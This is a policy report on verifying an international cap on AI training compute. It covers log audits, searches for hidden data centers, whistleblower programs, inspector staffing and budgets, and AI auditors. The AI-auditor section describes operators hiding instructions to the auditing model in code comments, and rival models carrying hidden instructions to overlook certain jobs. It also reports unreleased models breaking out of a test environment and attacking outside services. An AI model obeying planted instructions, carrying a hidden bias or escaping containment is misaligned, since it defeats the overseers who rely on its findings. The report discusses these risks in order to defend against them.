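Declared figures are difficult to check when they are odd but not clearly false. An auditor may have to judge whether 28% utilization is believable for a particular model and set of chips. If the records show that a run went back 4,000 steps on day 41, the cause could be unstable training, or the operator could be making an excuse for missing hours. A job labeled "evaluation" that writes 15 terabytes to disk every hour might actually be training. Someone who has kept a run going on tens of thousands of chips can often settle such questions quickly, but an auditor without that experience would mostly have to accept the operator's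 explanation.

The assignments below are estimates.

| Task | Design the method | Vet the equipment | Carry it out | Judge an anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up declared FLOP and chip-hours | Technical professional | Not needed | General inspector | Rare specialist |
| Compare the register with bills and meters | Technical professional | Technical professional | Technical professional | Technical professional |
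| Judge a utilization figure | Rare specialist | Not needed | Rare specialist | Rare specialist |
| Re-run segments of training | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Rare specialist |
| Re-run samples of inference | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Rare specialist |
| Sort jobs into capabilities research and other work | Rare specialist | Technical professional, for the sorting software | Technical professional | Rare specialist |
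| Link runs split across jobs or sites | Rare specialist | Not needed | Technical professional | Rare specialist or intelligence service |

The specialists need to read only the logs that software and ordinary auditors can't clear. If 99% of 10,000 jobs a week were cleared, the remaining 100, at two hours each, would be full-time work for five people at a single site. All five would need to understand how leading developers train their models, but not currently work for one.

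## Looking for undeclared chips and data centers

The checks described so far start from something the operator has declared, such as a chip list or a training run. A search for undeclared chips has no declaration to start from, so the verifier has to search a whole country for something that may not exist. If it finds nothing, it can't easily tell whether the country is obeying the rules or the search missed something.

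Random inspection works well inside a data center but is impractical across a whole country. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. If 20 of them held secret chips, inspectors would have to visit about 820,000 to have a 95% chance of entering at least one of the 20. (If they visit a share f of all buildings, they miss all 20 with probability (1 − f)^20, which falls to 5% when f is about 14%.) The verifier therefore needs leads on which buildings to inspect, and finding those leads is most of the work.

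### What satellites can see

Satellite images can show the equipment that keeps chips running, though not the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group maps data centers, describes three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: outdoor cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less are sharp enough to count the fans. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-meter pixels, which are enough to spot cleared land and new roofs.

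*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), examines what satellite images can add to companies' own announcements. It concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and be hard to recognize. Images are most useful during construction, when the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builders plan. Once a site is running, little visibly changes except the cars in the parking lot. FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch.

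Overhead images are much better for checking statements about a known site than for finding an undeclared one. In April 2025 the data-center company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but an image taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center, but photographs from an airplane showed 35.

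Infrared cameras can detect heat, which Wasil and colleagues consider hard to mask. But sunlight can obscure the heat from a small site. At midday the sun delivers about one kilowatt per square meter, so a flat roof of 2,000 square meters receives about 2 megawatts, nearly three times the heat from 500 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. Night images avoid this problem, but the free ones from the American Landsat satellites have pixels 100 meters wide, which blend a small building with its neighbors.

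An operator could also put the data center underground or pump its heat into a large body of water, as Wasil and colleagues point out. A river flowing at 500 cubic meters a second could absorb all 140 megawatts from the example site and warm by less than 0.1 degrees Celsius.

### How much open analysts find

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled public data on more than 500 systems, estimated its own coverage at 10% to 20%. The two projects define their subjects differently, but open mapping has probably improved considerably.

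Most discoveries begin with a tip. The *New York Times*, for example, alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. The analysts knew only the county, so they looked for freshly cleared land, then recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They came across other companies' sites in Ohio while looking for Meta's Prometheus data center. Prometheus combines tents, rented space and ordinary data-center buildings, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

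None of these companies was running a secret site under a treaty. A state that wanted to hide a data center would announce nothing and publish no permits. Epoch AI's database also covers mostly American sites, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger data center in China.

Epoch AI estimates a site's size by counting its cooling units and calculating their capacity from manufacturers' specifications. For seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha, the calculated capacity was 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its estimates of the power used for computing are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a 140-megawatt site, 80% of estimates would therefore fall between 100 and 196 megawatts, a range far too wide to reveal an extra 11 megawatts used for a secret training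 run.

Some errors are larger, such as when Epoch AI mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter, but someone hiding older chips could still use it.

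Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a hidden site, and its search would find such a site 46% of the time. That is a generous figure, since Epoch AI's 46% mostly describes sites that nobody is hiding. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden site falls only to

(0.2 × 0.54) / (0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8) = 12%.

With a search that works 90% of the time, it would fall to 2.4%. But nobody knows how often a search for hidden data centers works, so the verifier would have to guess the most important number in the calculation.

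### Electricity, permits and money

National electricity statistics can't reveal a hidden data center with 10,000 chips, which would draw about 14 megawatts. China generates more than 1,100 gigawatts on average, about 80,000 times as much. Local records are more useful, because a distribution company knows its large customers and can see which ones draw nearly the same power at 3 a.m. on a Sunday as on a weekday afternoon. A power engineer with those records could list suspected sites in a few weeks. Without the country's cooperation, a foreign government would have to steal the records.

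Wasil and colleagues warn that an operator could put a data center inside a power plant and take electricity before it reaches the grid's meters. To catch this, an engineer would have to compare the plant's fuel or water use with the power it sells.

Construction permits cost almost nothing to check where local governments publish them. In the United States, data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often includes blueprints, an address and the owner's name. The generators' capacity roughly indicates the site's size, but Epoch AI warns that some large data centers have backup capacity far below their power use.

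Financial records can also help reveal undeclared data centers. At $30,000 each, 10,000 chips cost $300 million, and the owner must also buy transformers and chillers. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already flag suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, one bank's report led American investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. An operator could split the purchase among shell companies, though a forensic accountant might connect them by combining bank data with customs records. If a state pays its own chip factory through its own bank, outsiders may see no record of the payment.

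### What only an intelligence service has

Intelligence services have sharper satellite images than open-source analysts. In 2019 President Trump published an American satellite photograph of an Iranian launch site, and outside experts estimated its resolution at about 10 centimeters. But even an image that sharp doesn't show what is inside a building. Services gain more from sources that can reveal this, such as a hacked purchasing system, an intercepted call between engineers or an informant who repairs the chillers.

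Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among their six sources of evidence but treat satellite images and open sources only as less robust supplements. A state can start collecting intelligence without anyone's agreement. It is unclear how well this would work against hidden data centers, and the intelligence services that know most about it have good reasons not to publish.

### Ten thousand chips in one building, then in twenty

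Suppose an operator hides 10,000 chips of the kind at the example site. Together they draw 14 megawatts, and at 40% of their rated speed they would reach 10^26 FLOP in 289 days. The table compares putting them in one building with spreading them over 20 ordinary ones. It assumes that a large chiller removes 1.5 megawatts of heat, that a large generator supplies 2.5 megawatts, and that the single building needs 40 staff while each of the 20 needs five.

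| Sign | One building | Each of 20 buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 313, on about 940 square meters | 16, on about 48 square meters |
| Electricity | 14 megawatts, like 11,500 American homes | 0.7 megawatts, like 575 homes |
| Cooling | Ten large chillers | One small chiller |
| Backup power | Six large generators | One small generator |
| Cost of chips | $300 million | $15 million |
| Data sent to the other buildings | None | Up to 8 terabytes a day |
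| Staff | 40 | 5, or 100 in all |

The single building is far below the size at which FAS expects satellite images to work well, so an analyst scanning a whole country would probably miss it. But an analyst who had a tip about the building should be able to confirm fairly easily that it is a data center, because ten chillers and six generators are a lot for a building with few trucks and no visible product.

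If 10,000 chips were split among 20 small buildings, each building would look like a cold store or a small factory, and satellite images would be nearly useless for finding them. A good registry would still show the purchase of the chips, and investigators might trace the 20 steady electrical loads to one owner.

The buildings would also have to exchange data to train one model. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, an update for a trillion-parameter model takes up 27 gigabytes. A building that sent one every five minutes would send almost 8 terabytes a day. An ordinary business line of 10 gigabits a second could carry each update in 22 seconds. Encryption would hide the contents but not the timing, so a telephone company or an intelligence service might notice 20 buildings sending bursts together day and night. The operator could disguise the pattern by sending dummy data between the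 bursts.

Spreading the chips across 20 buildings also gives the verifier 20 chances to find one. If each building had a 5% chance of discovery, independent of the others, the chance that someone would find at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the single large building had a 50% chance of discovery, spreading out would lower the risk only if each small building's chance was below 3.4%. Keeping it that low seems achievable against satellites but is harder against informants, since the operator needs more people. Finding one building would expose only 5% of the chips, but investigators could then trace its suppliers and data line to the rest.

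### How much compute could stay hidden

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed scenario for a US-China agreement. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, reports that the plan would track 98.5% of chips through audited sites and measures that let each side watch the other. The plan assumes that untrackable compute will take about ten years to become feasible. At the optimistic end of the project's 80% confidence range, 0.1% of the world's compute escapes monitoring.

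The table applies both percentages to today's stock, equivalent to about 15 million H100s, and to the 100 million that Cankaya's figures suggest for 2027. It assumes that all the hidden chips work on a single run of 10^26 FLOP.

| Share hidden | Chips hidden today | Time for the run | Chips hidden in 2027 | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 225,000 | 13 days | 1.5 million | 2 days |
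| 0.1% | 15,000 | 193 days | 100,000 | 29 days |

So even under the optimistic estimate, there would be enough hidden compute to break the example cap if one party controlled all of it. That amount would be a much smaller problem for an agreement that only needs to keep secret projects far behind the legal ones.

These percentages are judgments about a system that nobody has built. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* describes its scenario as mainly a recommendation, not a prediction. The case for optimism is that only a handful of factories make the chips and large data centers are visible from space. The project also considered a secret Chinese program under a hydroelectric dam and concluded that it would probably fail. The dam would provide power and cooling, but the program would still need unregistered chips.

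Critics disagree about how dangerous such a program would be. One would prefer to dismantle the chip supply chain, estimates that espionage would then have a more than 70% chance of uncovering a secret project, and expects most of the hidden GPUs to break within about five years, with no replacements. They consider Plan A riskier because the owners of a secretly built AI could use it to seize some of the large legal data centers and robot factories that the plan allows. The opposing argument is that 100,000 hidden GPUs would give little advantage if there were many legal ones, but might be decisive if nobody else had any.

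The 70% figure is a personal guess. The critic also expects the United States and China to be too afraid of AI to cheat, which seems optimistic because either government could still gain power from a more capable model than its rival is allowed to have.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

A secret data center needs electricians, chip technicians and people who know how to train large models, any of whom could report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to implement, and recommend that reports be narrow in scope and go to the verifier rather than the public. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also values protected employees as witnesses who can credibly confirm their employer's claims.

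Wasil and colleagues propose secure anonymous channels, legal support, job protection and cash rewards for whistleblowers. Their model is the American program for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2018 the program awarded three people $83 million for reporting Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. That was a fifth of the firm's $415 million settlement in 2016. If a treaty produced no fines to share, its members would have to fund the rewards themselves. A $10 million reward would be small compared with the $300 million that the hidden chips cost.

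Suppose 100 people know about a site. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the probability that at least one of them will is 63%. If each has a 0.1% chance, that probability is less than 10%.

The main objection is that a state can silence its staff. It can monitor their phones, keep them on a closed base or threaten their families, and no reward makes up for that. These measures affect everyone at once, so the chance that somebody talks could be close to zero no matter how many people know.

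Regular interviews can help inspectors find undeclared sites. If inspectors meet a random selection of employees every few months, being interviewed doesn't mark anyone as an informant, and employees don't have to find a safe way to make contact. The interviewer could see each person alone, ask for ordinary details, such as who covers the night shift or where a colleague now works, and compare the answers, since invented stories often conflict. If ten of 500 employees know about a secret site, interviewing 59 at random gives a 72% chance of meeting at least one of them, though the interviewer would still have to notice if that person lied. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie-detection technology might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

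AI Frontiers argues that questioning staff and inspecting hardware would make an unapproved training run about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of air-traffic control. That may be true at a declared site, but inspectors wouldn't know whom to interview at a hidden one. They would have to look for people missing from the declared sites. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly suspected a bomb project. Inspectors could similarly ask what happened to the engineers who ran a company's last large training run.

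Interviewing requires training but no new technology. Interviewers have to speak the local language, know enough about data centers to recognize a strange answer, and avoid exposing the people who help them.

### From a secret finding to proof

An intelligence service that finds a hidden site may not want to say so, because that could reveal how it found the site. After the 2019 photograph of the Iranian launch site appeared, amateur satellite watchers worked out which satellite had taken it. Revealing what an informant said can get the informant killed. A government that does share its evidence may not be believed, since others can't check how it got the evidence. In 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories, relying largely on an informant who had made them up.

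Delay can ruin evidence of an undeclared site. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in Syria. The United States waited until April 2008 to release its evidence that the building had been a nuclear reactor, including photographs from inside. By then Syria had cleared the site. IAEA inspectors still found uranium particles there, but the agency took until 2011 to conclude that the building was "very likely" a reactor. An emptied data center wouldn't leave a trace as distinctive as uranium.

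The usual way around this is to treat intelligence as a tip. A government gives inspectors an address, and they collect evidence that everyone can see. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a suspect's refusal to let them in as a violation. Inspectors still need to arrive quickly, because an operator could remove 10,000 chips in a few days. In their servers, the chips weigh about 160 tonnes and would fit on eight or nine large trucks. Removing the chillers and the substation would take much longer.

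A state without its own satellites can still search for undeclared data centers using commercial images. FAS puts their price at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so covering a country the size of Malaysia once would cost about $5 million at the lowest price. Looking for new construction in free images, then buying sharper ones of suspicious sites, would cost less. Several states could share a team of analysts or leave the work to the verification body. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states report and to plan its inspections. Wasil and colleagues suggest that states promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, as in US-Russian arms control.

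### Who could search

The assignments below are estimates.

| Task | Design the method | Vet the equipment | Carry it out | Judge an anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search commercial images and permits | Technical professional | Not needed | Technical professional | Technical professional |
| Search electricity records | Technical professional | Technical professional | Technical professional | Technical professional |
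| Trace purchases and payments | Technical professional | Not needed | Technical professional | Technical professional or intelligence service |
| Intercept communications and recruit informants | Intelligence service | Intelligence service | Intelligence service | Intelligence service |
| Run a whistleblower program | Technical professional | Rare specialist, for the secure channel | General inspector | Technical professional |
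| Interview staff | Technical professional | Not needed | General inspector | Rare specialist, for technical answers |

### How much doubt to accept

No search will prove that a country has no hidden chips, so governments must decide how much doubt to accept. However, Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* that certain preparations would reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements to a level that nuclear verification has managed successfully.

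Daley is more worried, because each additional check may reveal something of strategic value, and better analysis lets the other side infer more from the same data. If governments limit the checks to protect their secrets, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more checks. Daley also asks whether detection would come soon enough to be useful, which for the 10,000-chip site means within 289 days.

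Negotiators could allow for this when they set the limit. The same hidden chips would need almost eight years to exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which gives the verifier far more time to find them. But every declared data center could then also train models ten times larger.

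## Staffing and equipping a verification body

A body verifying a FLOP cap at the world's large data centers would need roughly 400 staff, fewer than a quarter of whom would inspect sites. The table lists the main checks and the people needed at each stage. Like the earlier tables, it contains estimates.

| Check | Design the method | Vet the equipment | Carry it out | Judge an anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
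| Match factory, customs and registry records | Technical professional | Technical professional | General inspector | Technical professional |
| Judge a factory's yield | Technical professional | Technical professional | Technical professional | Rare specialist, for the newest processes |
| Trace hidden owners | Technical professional | Not needed | Technical professional | Technical professional or intelligence service |
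| Time a chip's reply | Technical professional | Rare specialist | General inspector | Technical professional |
| Count racks and read serial numbers | Technical professional | Technical professional | General inspector | Technical professional |
| Open and test servers | Technical professional | Technical professional | Technical professional | Rare specialist, if a chip may be altered |
| Place and check seals and cameras | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | General inspector | Rare specialist, if someone may have forged a seal |
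| Record current at single chips | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Technical professional | Rare specialist |
| Tap network cables | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Rare specialist |
| Check a chip's signed records | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | General inspector | Rare specialist |
| Compare a sample chip with its design | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | Rare specialist |
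| Check proofs of sampled replies | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Rare specialist |
| Add up declared training | Technical professional | Not needed | General inspector | Rare specialist |
| Re-run samples of training or inference | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Rare specialist |
| Sort jobs by purpose | Rare specialist | Technical professional | Technical professional | Rare specialist |
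| Search images, permits and electricity records | Technical professional | Technical professional | Technical professional | Technical professional |
| Interview staff | Technical professional | Not needed | General inspector | Rare specialist, for technical answers |
| Collect secret intelligence | Intelligence service | Intelligence service | Intelligence service | Intelligence service |

Rare specialists carry out only one of these 18 checks themselves. Most of their work comes before an inspection, when they design methods and vet equipment, or after it, when they explain odd results. The body can therefore keep them at headquarters or in a laboratory and send them the findings. Cankaya divides the work similarly. People at the site check that devices are wired and installed correctly, but they don't have to examine the silicon in depth.

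### How many field inspectors

The estimate rests on five assumptions:

- The agreement covers 100 large sites.
- Each site gets four visits a year.
- Each visit takes five inspectors.
- Each visit lasts five working days.
- An inspector can spend 100 to 140 days a year at sites. Travel, reports, training and leave take up the rest.

That makes 100 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 10,000 inspector-days, or between 71 and 100 inspectors.

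A visit to the example site needs about 25 inspector-days. Counting the racks and scanning 299 serial numbers takes three inspector-days, opening 59 servers takes 11, tracing their cables takes four, and a two-person walk through the building takes four. The total is 22, which leaves about three for checking seals. Engineers or technicians have to do about 15 days of this work, so they should fill three of the five places on the team.

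The number of inspectors needed is sensitive to the number of visits. Twelve full visits a year would take 214 to 300 inspectors. A plan with a smaller staff would keep the four full visits and add eight short ones, in which two people spend two days scanning labels. The short visits would take only 23 to 32 more inspectors.

The number of inspectors needed also depends on the number of sites. If all 100 sites were as large as the example site, they would hold 10 million chips, about two thirds of today's stock. If the other 5 million chips were in sites of 5,000 each, one short visit a year to each of those 1,000 sites would take another 29 to 40 inspectors.

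### The rest of the staff

The other posts are harder to estimate because nobody has run most of these checks at scale. The table shows one plausible set of numbers for the 100 large sites.

| Post | Number | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Field inspectors and engineers | 71–100 | 10,000 inspector-days |
| On-call technicians near the sites | 60 | 24 broken seals a week at each site, one hour each |
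| Monitoring room, open day and night | 20 | Four desks, five people to keep each one staffed |
| Auditors for registries and bills | 20 | Five sites per auditor |
| Engineers with experience of large training runs | 50 | 1,000 unexplained jobs a week, two hours each |
| Chip and equipment specialists | 20 | Four new designs to vet a year, five people each |
| Analysts searching for hidden sites | 15 | Three regional teams of five |
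| Interviewers and whistleblower staff | 10 | Five languages, two people each |
| Managers, lawyers, translators, IT and security staff | 106–118 | 40% of all the posts above |
| **Total** | **372–413** | |

The table's estimate of 50 training engineers is its least certain number. If each site runs 10,000 jobs a week, the body has to screen a million a week in total. Fifty engineers would be enough if software and ordinary auditors could clear 99.9% of those jobs. If they cleared only 99%, the body would need 500 engineers, more than all its other staff combined. It would need far fewer under a complete halt to training, because operators would have no permitted training to explain.

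If each of the 70 rare specialists costs $600,000 a year, everyone else costs $200,000, and travel costs $5,000 per inspector per visit, the verification body would cost between $112 million and $121 million a year to run. IFP recommends a staff of 184 and a budget of $84 million for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. That is $457,000 per person, and at the same rate the verification body would cost $170 million to $189 million.

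### Laboratories and equipment

Equipment would cost far more than staff. At the prices Cankaya uses for network taps, equipping the example site would cost about $4.7 billion, and equipping 100 such sites would cost about $465 billion. The table applies the cost estimates from earlier sections to all 100 sites.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, at an assumed $1,000 each | 62,500 | $63 million |
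| Network taps at the edge of each site | 100 sites | Less than $47 million |
| Network taps between racks | 100 sites | $0.9 billion to $7 billion |
| Trusted clusters for re-running work | 1,000 chips per site | $3 billion |

The total is between $4 billion and $10 billion, or about 1% to 2% of what the sites cost. Cankaya suggests that network taps should cost less than 5% as much as the computing they monitor, and ideally less than 1%. If the rules allowed several operators to share one trusted cluster, the figure in the last row would be much smaller.

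The body would also need its own hardware for experiments. IFP puts an advanced AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system at more than $3 million and an ideal cluster for building prototypes at perhaps tens of millions. It also cites RAND's estimates that a data center secure enough to protect a leading model from theft by a state would cost $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million at full size. A verification body that holds operators' code, even briefly, would probably need close to that level of security.

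Mass-producing sensors is another constraint. Baker and colleagues note that precise measurements might require one for every chip, and so millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be far easier to supply but would leave a larger margin of error.

### Comparison with nuclear and chemical inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared an AI inspectorate with the two best-known international inspectorates. They report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. According to the IAEA's report for 2024, which gives the same figures, the agency's workload is still growing.

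IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days at sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is nearly five days per activity, compared with 25 inspector-days for each data-center visit. An AI inspectorate covering 100 sites would therefore do about 70% as much fieldwork as the IAEA does at 1,300. Much of the extra time per visit goes to opening servers, and the inspectorate could spend less time on this after enough inspections had found no violations.

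The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, is smaller, with about 100 inspectors according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. OPCW (2025) adopted a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and plans 210 inspections of chemical companies that year and 241 in 2027.

The OPCW's training records give a rough check on the figure of 100 inspectors. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that 11 new inspectors completed their initial training in the previous year. Inspectors can normally stay for at most seven years, so 11 recruits a year would sustain a force of at most 77. But the OPCW has also started rehiring former inspectors, so 100 seems plausible.

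Initial training at the two bodies typically lasts three to six months, and more courses follow. In the year to mid-2025, OPCW inspectors handled live chemical warfare agents in Slovakia and Serbia, practiced interviews in Geneva and took a course in diplomatic negotiation. Some also had to renew certificates. AI inspectors would need the training in interviewing and negotiation, but not breathing apparatus. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so AI inspectors would also need retraining more often than chemical inspectors, whose 1997 protocols still largely work.

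An AI verification body would probably face the OPCW's administrative problems as well. Thirty-two member states were behind on their payments when the OPCW adopted the budget. Only three quarters of members either required no visa or had issued or promised the two-year visas that inspectors are supposed to get. More than half had never told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use. An AI treaty could make these arrangements a condition of joining.

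### The pay gap

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectors' range fits the UN salary scale for mid-level professionals. UN salaries are usually free of national income tax, so the gap in take-home pay is somewhat smaller.

At industry rates, the 50 training engineers would cost between $25 million and $150 million a year. The upper figure is more than the OPCW's entire budget. At inspectors' rates they would cost $4 million to $6.5 million, but few would accept. Pay isn't the only thing that attracts researchers, though. The UK AI Security Institute has hired from leading AI companies while advertising technical posts at up to about £145,000.

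The pool of qualified people is also small. Baker and colleagues counted the names credited on three well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Some people may appear twice in the total of 2,070, and many worked on data, testing or products. If one in ten had helped keep a large training run going, those three projects would supply about 200 candidates, and the verification body would want a quarter of them. Both the pool and the competition to hire from it have grown since.

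### Borrowing people

Secondment, in which a company lends an employee and keeps paying them, would solve the pay problem, but it creates a worse problem if the employee later takes a rival's secrets, or the verifier's methods, back to the company. The body could limit secondees to designing tests and explaining readings with the operator's name removed. Secondees could also agree not to work on unreleased models for some months afterward, though companies may not lend their best engineers on those terms. Six months of training would take up 25% of a two-year secondment, compared with 7% of a seven-year post.

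Contractors suit work that comes in bursts, such as vetting a new chip. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies hire private AI specialists to help analyze intelligence on foreign developers. For technical audits, outside organizations such as METR and Apollo already evaluate models, but *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that such evaluators are often short of resources and information about how developers build their models. To keep contractors independent of the companies they examine, the verification body should choose and pay them, even if the operator later reimburses it.

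Retired industry staff have fewer career conflicts, although they may still own shares in a company they inspect. Knowledge of training methods goes out of date faster than knowledge of chip hardware. After five years away, a former chip laboratory employee can probably still recognize a forged seal or a suspicious circuit, but a former member of a training team has never worked with the current methods.

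The OPCW has told its members that its seven-year limit on staff service makes it hard to keep a balance of technical skills and to pass on knowledge. In November 2024 the members allowed it to rehire former inspectors, and it reports a noticeable improvement. An AI verification body could avoid the problem by giving specialists long contracts from the start.

Verification bodies can share laboratories more easily than staff. The OPCW has one mobile laboratory for on-site work and sends other samples to a network of national laboratories. The OPCW regularly tests these laboratories' proficiency and updates its list of approved laboratories after each round of tests.

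The same system could work for chips. The body would send chips from one random sample to two laboratories in rival countries, so that neither could hide a finding alone. To test proficiency, it could send every laboratory some chips with an altered circuit and see which laboratories found the change. These test chips would be expensive to make. A laboratory that found a known kind of alteration might also still miss a new one, which is less of a problem in chemical analysis because chemists usually know which substances to look for.

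### AI tools that read code and logs

AI could do much of the screening that would otherwise take hundreds of engineers. Baker and colleagues compare fixed-rule software, human auditors and AI auditors as ways to test an operator's claims. Fixed-rule software is predictable, but its designers have to foresee every way an operator might cheat. Human auditors can follow up on what they find, but they remember the operator's secrets. An AI auditor can also follow up, and the verification body can erase its memory afterward.

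One way to use an AI auditor would be as follows:

1. Both sides choose a model and record a hash of its parameters, so neither can replace it later.
2. The operator loads its code and logs into a trusted cluster with no outside connection.
3. The AI reads them and runs further tests on anything suspicious.
4. The cluster releases only a yes or no, or a short list of jobs that need an explanation.
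5. Staff from both sides watch the cluster's memory being erased.

The hardest question about using an AI model for inspections is who can vouch for it, because the companies that make the best models are the ones being inspected. China would have good reason to suspect that an American model had a hidden instruction to overlook certain American computing jobs. A hash can show that the model hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not whether it already contained such an instruction.

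Each side could supply a model, and the cluster could clear a job only if both models classify it as compliant. If each model missed 5% of violations and their errors were independent, only 0.25% of violations would get past both. The real figure would be higher because models trained on similar data tend to make similar errors. Requiring both models to clear a job would also send more compliant jobs to human reviewers.

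An operator can also attack the tool directly. It could hide instructions to the AI in its code comments, or test disguised training jobs on a copy of the model until one passes. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details of a verification system secret while experts examine others in public. Following this approach, the verification body could use a public model but keep its exact instructions secret and change them often.

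The body could test the tool by hiding known violations among ordinary jobs. If the tool catches all 299 randomly chosen violations, the body can be 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than 1% of violations like those. The body learns much less about better-disguised violations, so the people who write the test cases should be as skilled as a state's own engineers. Specialists should also reread some of the jobs the tool has cleared. Rereading 299 a week, at two hours each, would take 15 people.

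Isolating the cluster protects outsiders as well as the operator. IFP recounts that in July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and attacked outside services. An AI auditor that broke out in the same way could carry a rival's code out of the cluster.

*AViD Workshop 2026* lists the use of AI for confidential analysis as an open question. For now, it seems safest to have AI flag suspicious jobs and people interpret them. If the AI flags nothing, that should count as one piece of evidence among several.

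### What existing agencies could supply

A new body could draw on existing agencies, but those with the most staff know the least about AI, and none has all the powers needed.

| Agency | Staff | Relevant powers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Customs and Border Protection | More than 60,000 | Open, detain and seize shipments | Little knowledge of chips, little role after delivery |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | About 500 to 600 in 2024 | License exports, check buyers, impose penalties | Needs the host country's consent to visit sites abroad |
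| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025 | Demand documents, evaluate models, seek fines | Powers concern models more than chips |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Test models by agreement with their developers | Cannot compel access |
| CAISI | IFP proposes 184 | Test models by agreement with their developers | Cannot compel access |

Customs services could start checking part numbers and serial numbers almost immediately, since they already have the officers and the legal authority. The export-control office is the natural place to keep a registry, and IFP recommends that BIS do so. IFP adds that the government's leading semiconductor experts work in the Commerce Department office that manages subsidies for chip factories, and that BIS and CAISI are in the same department.

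The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers over models. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. These powers would help verify declared training, but they do not provide for routine counts of the chips in a data hall.

The British and American institutes have the skills that are hardest to find, but they also have the weakest powers. IFP wants CAISI to place its own staff inside AI companies, where they would also learn how large training runs work. However, an institute that tests models mostly employs people who study what a model can do, and few of them will know how to find a hidden function in a chip.

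### Countries without a frontier developer

A country with no leading AI company may host data centers that a verifier needs to inspect. IFP notes that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing in third countries. The White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot used a cloud service to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. If so, Thailand could give a verifier electricity records, building permits and access to the site, none of which the United States or China could provide.

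Such countries can also supply people whom both rivals might accept. Baker and colleagues suggest a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. A university with a good hardware-security group could run one of the shared chip laboratories. A cheaper way to contribute is to provide places for inspectors to train, as Slovakia, Serbia and the Czech Republic, none of them a major power, have done for the OPCW.

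IFP proposes that countries with national AI institutes develop verification methods together and then encourage wider adoption. This is a sensible start, but a country without an institute may host more chips than a country with one. Countries that host chips should probably join while the methods are still under discussion, since their electricity companies and customs services will have to apply them.

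### Research that nobody has finished

Baker and colleagues list 14 selected research and infrastructure challenges and divide them into hardware, computer science and machine learning, and organizational work. The table sorts these challenges by description, and a few could fit in more than one row.

| Type of work | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Match a scanned chip with its design; develop open security designs; build network taps; build trusted clusters; build sensors; build tamper-proof server enclosures |
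| Computer science and machine learning | Recognize what a chip's code and data really are; check a declared job against network traffic; detect code and data made to fool re-execution; predict how fast a job should run and how much power it should draw |
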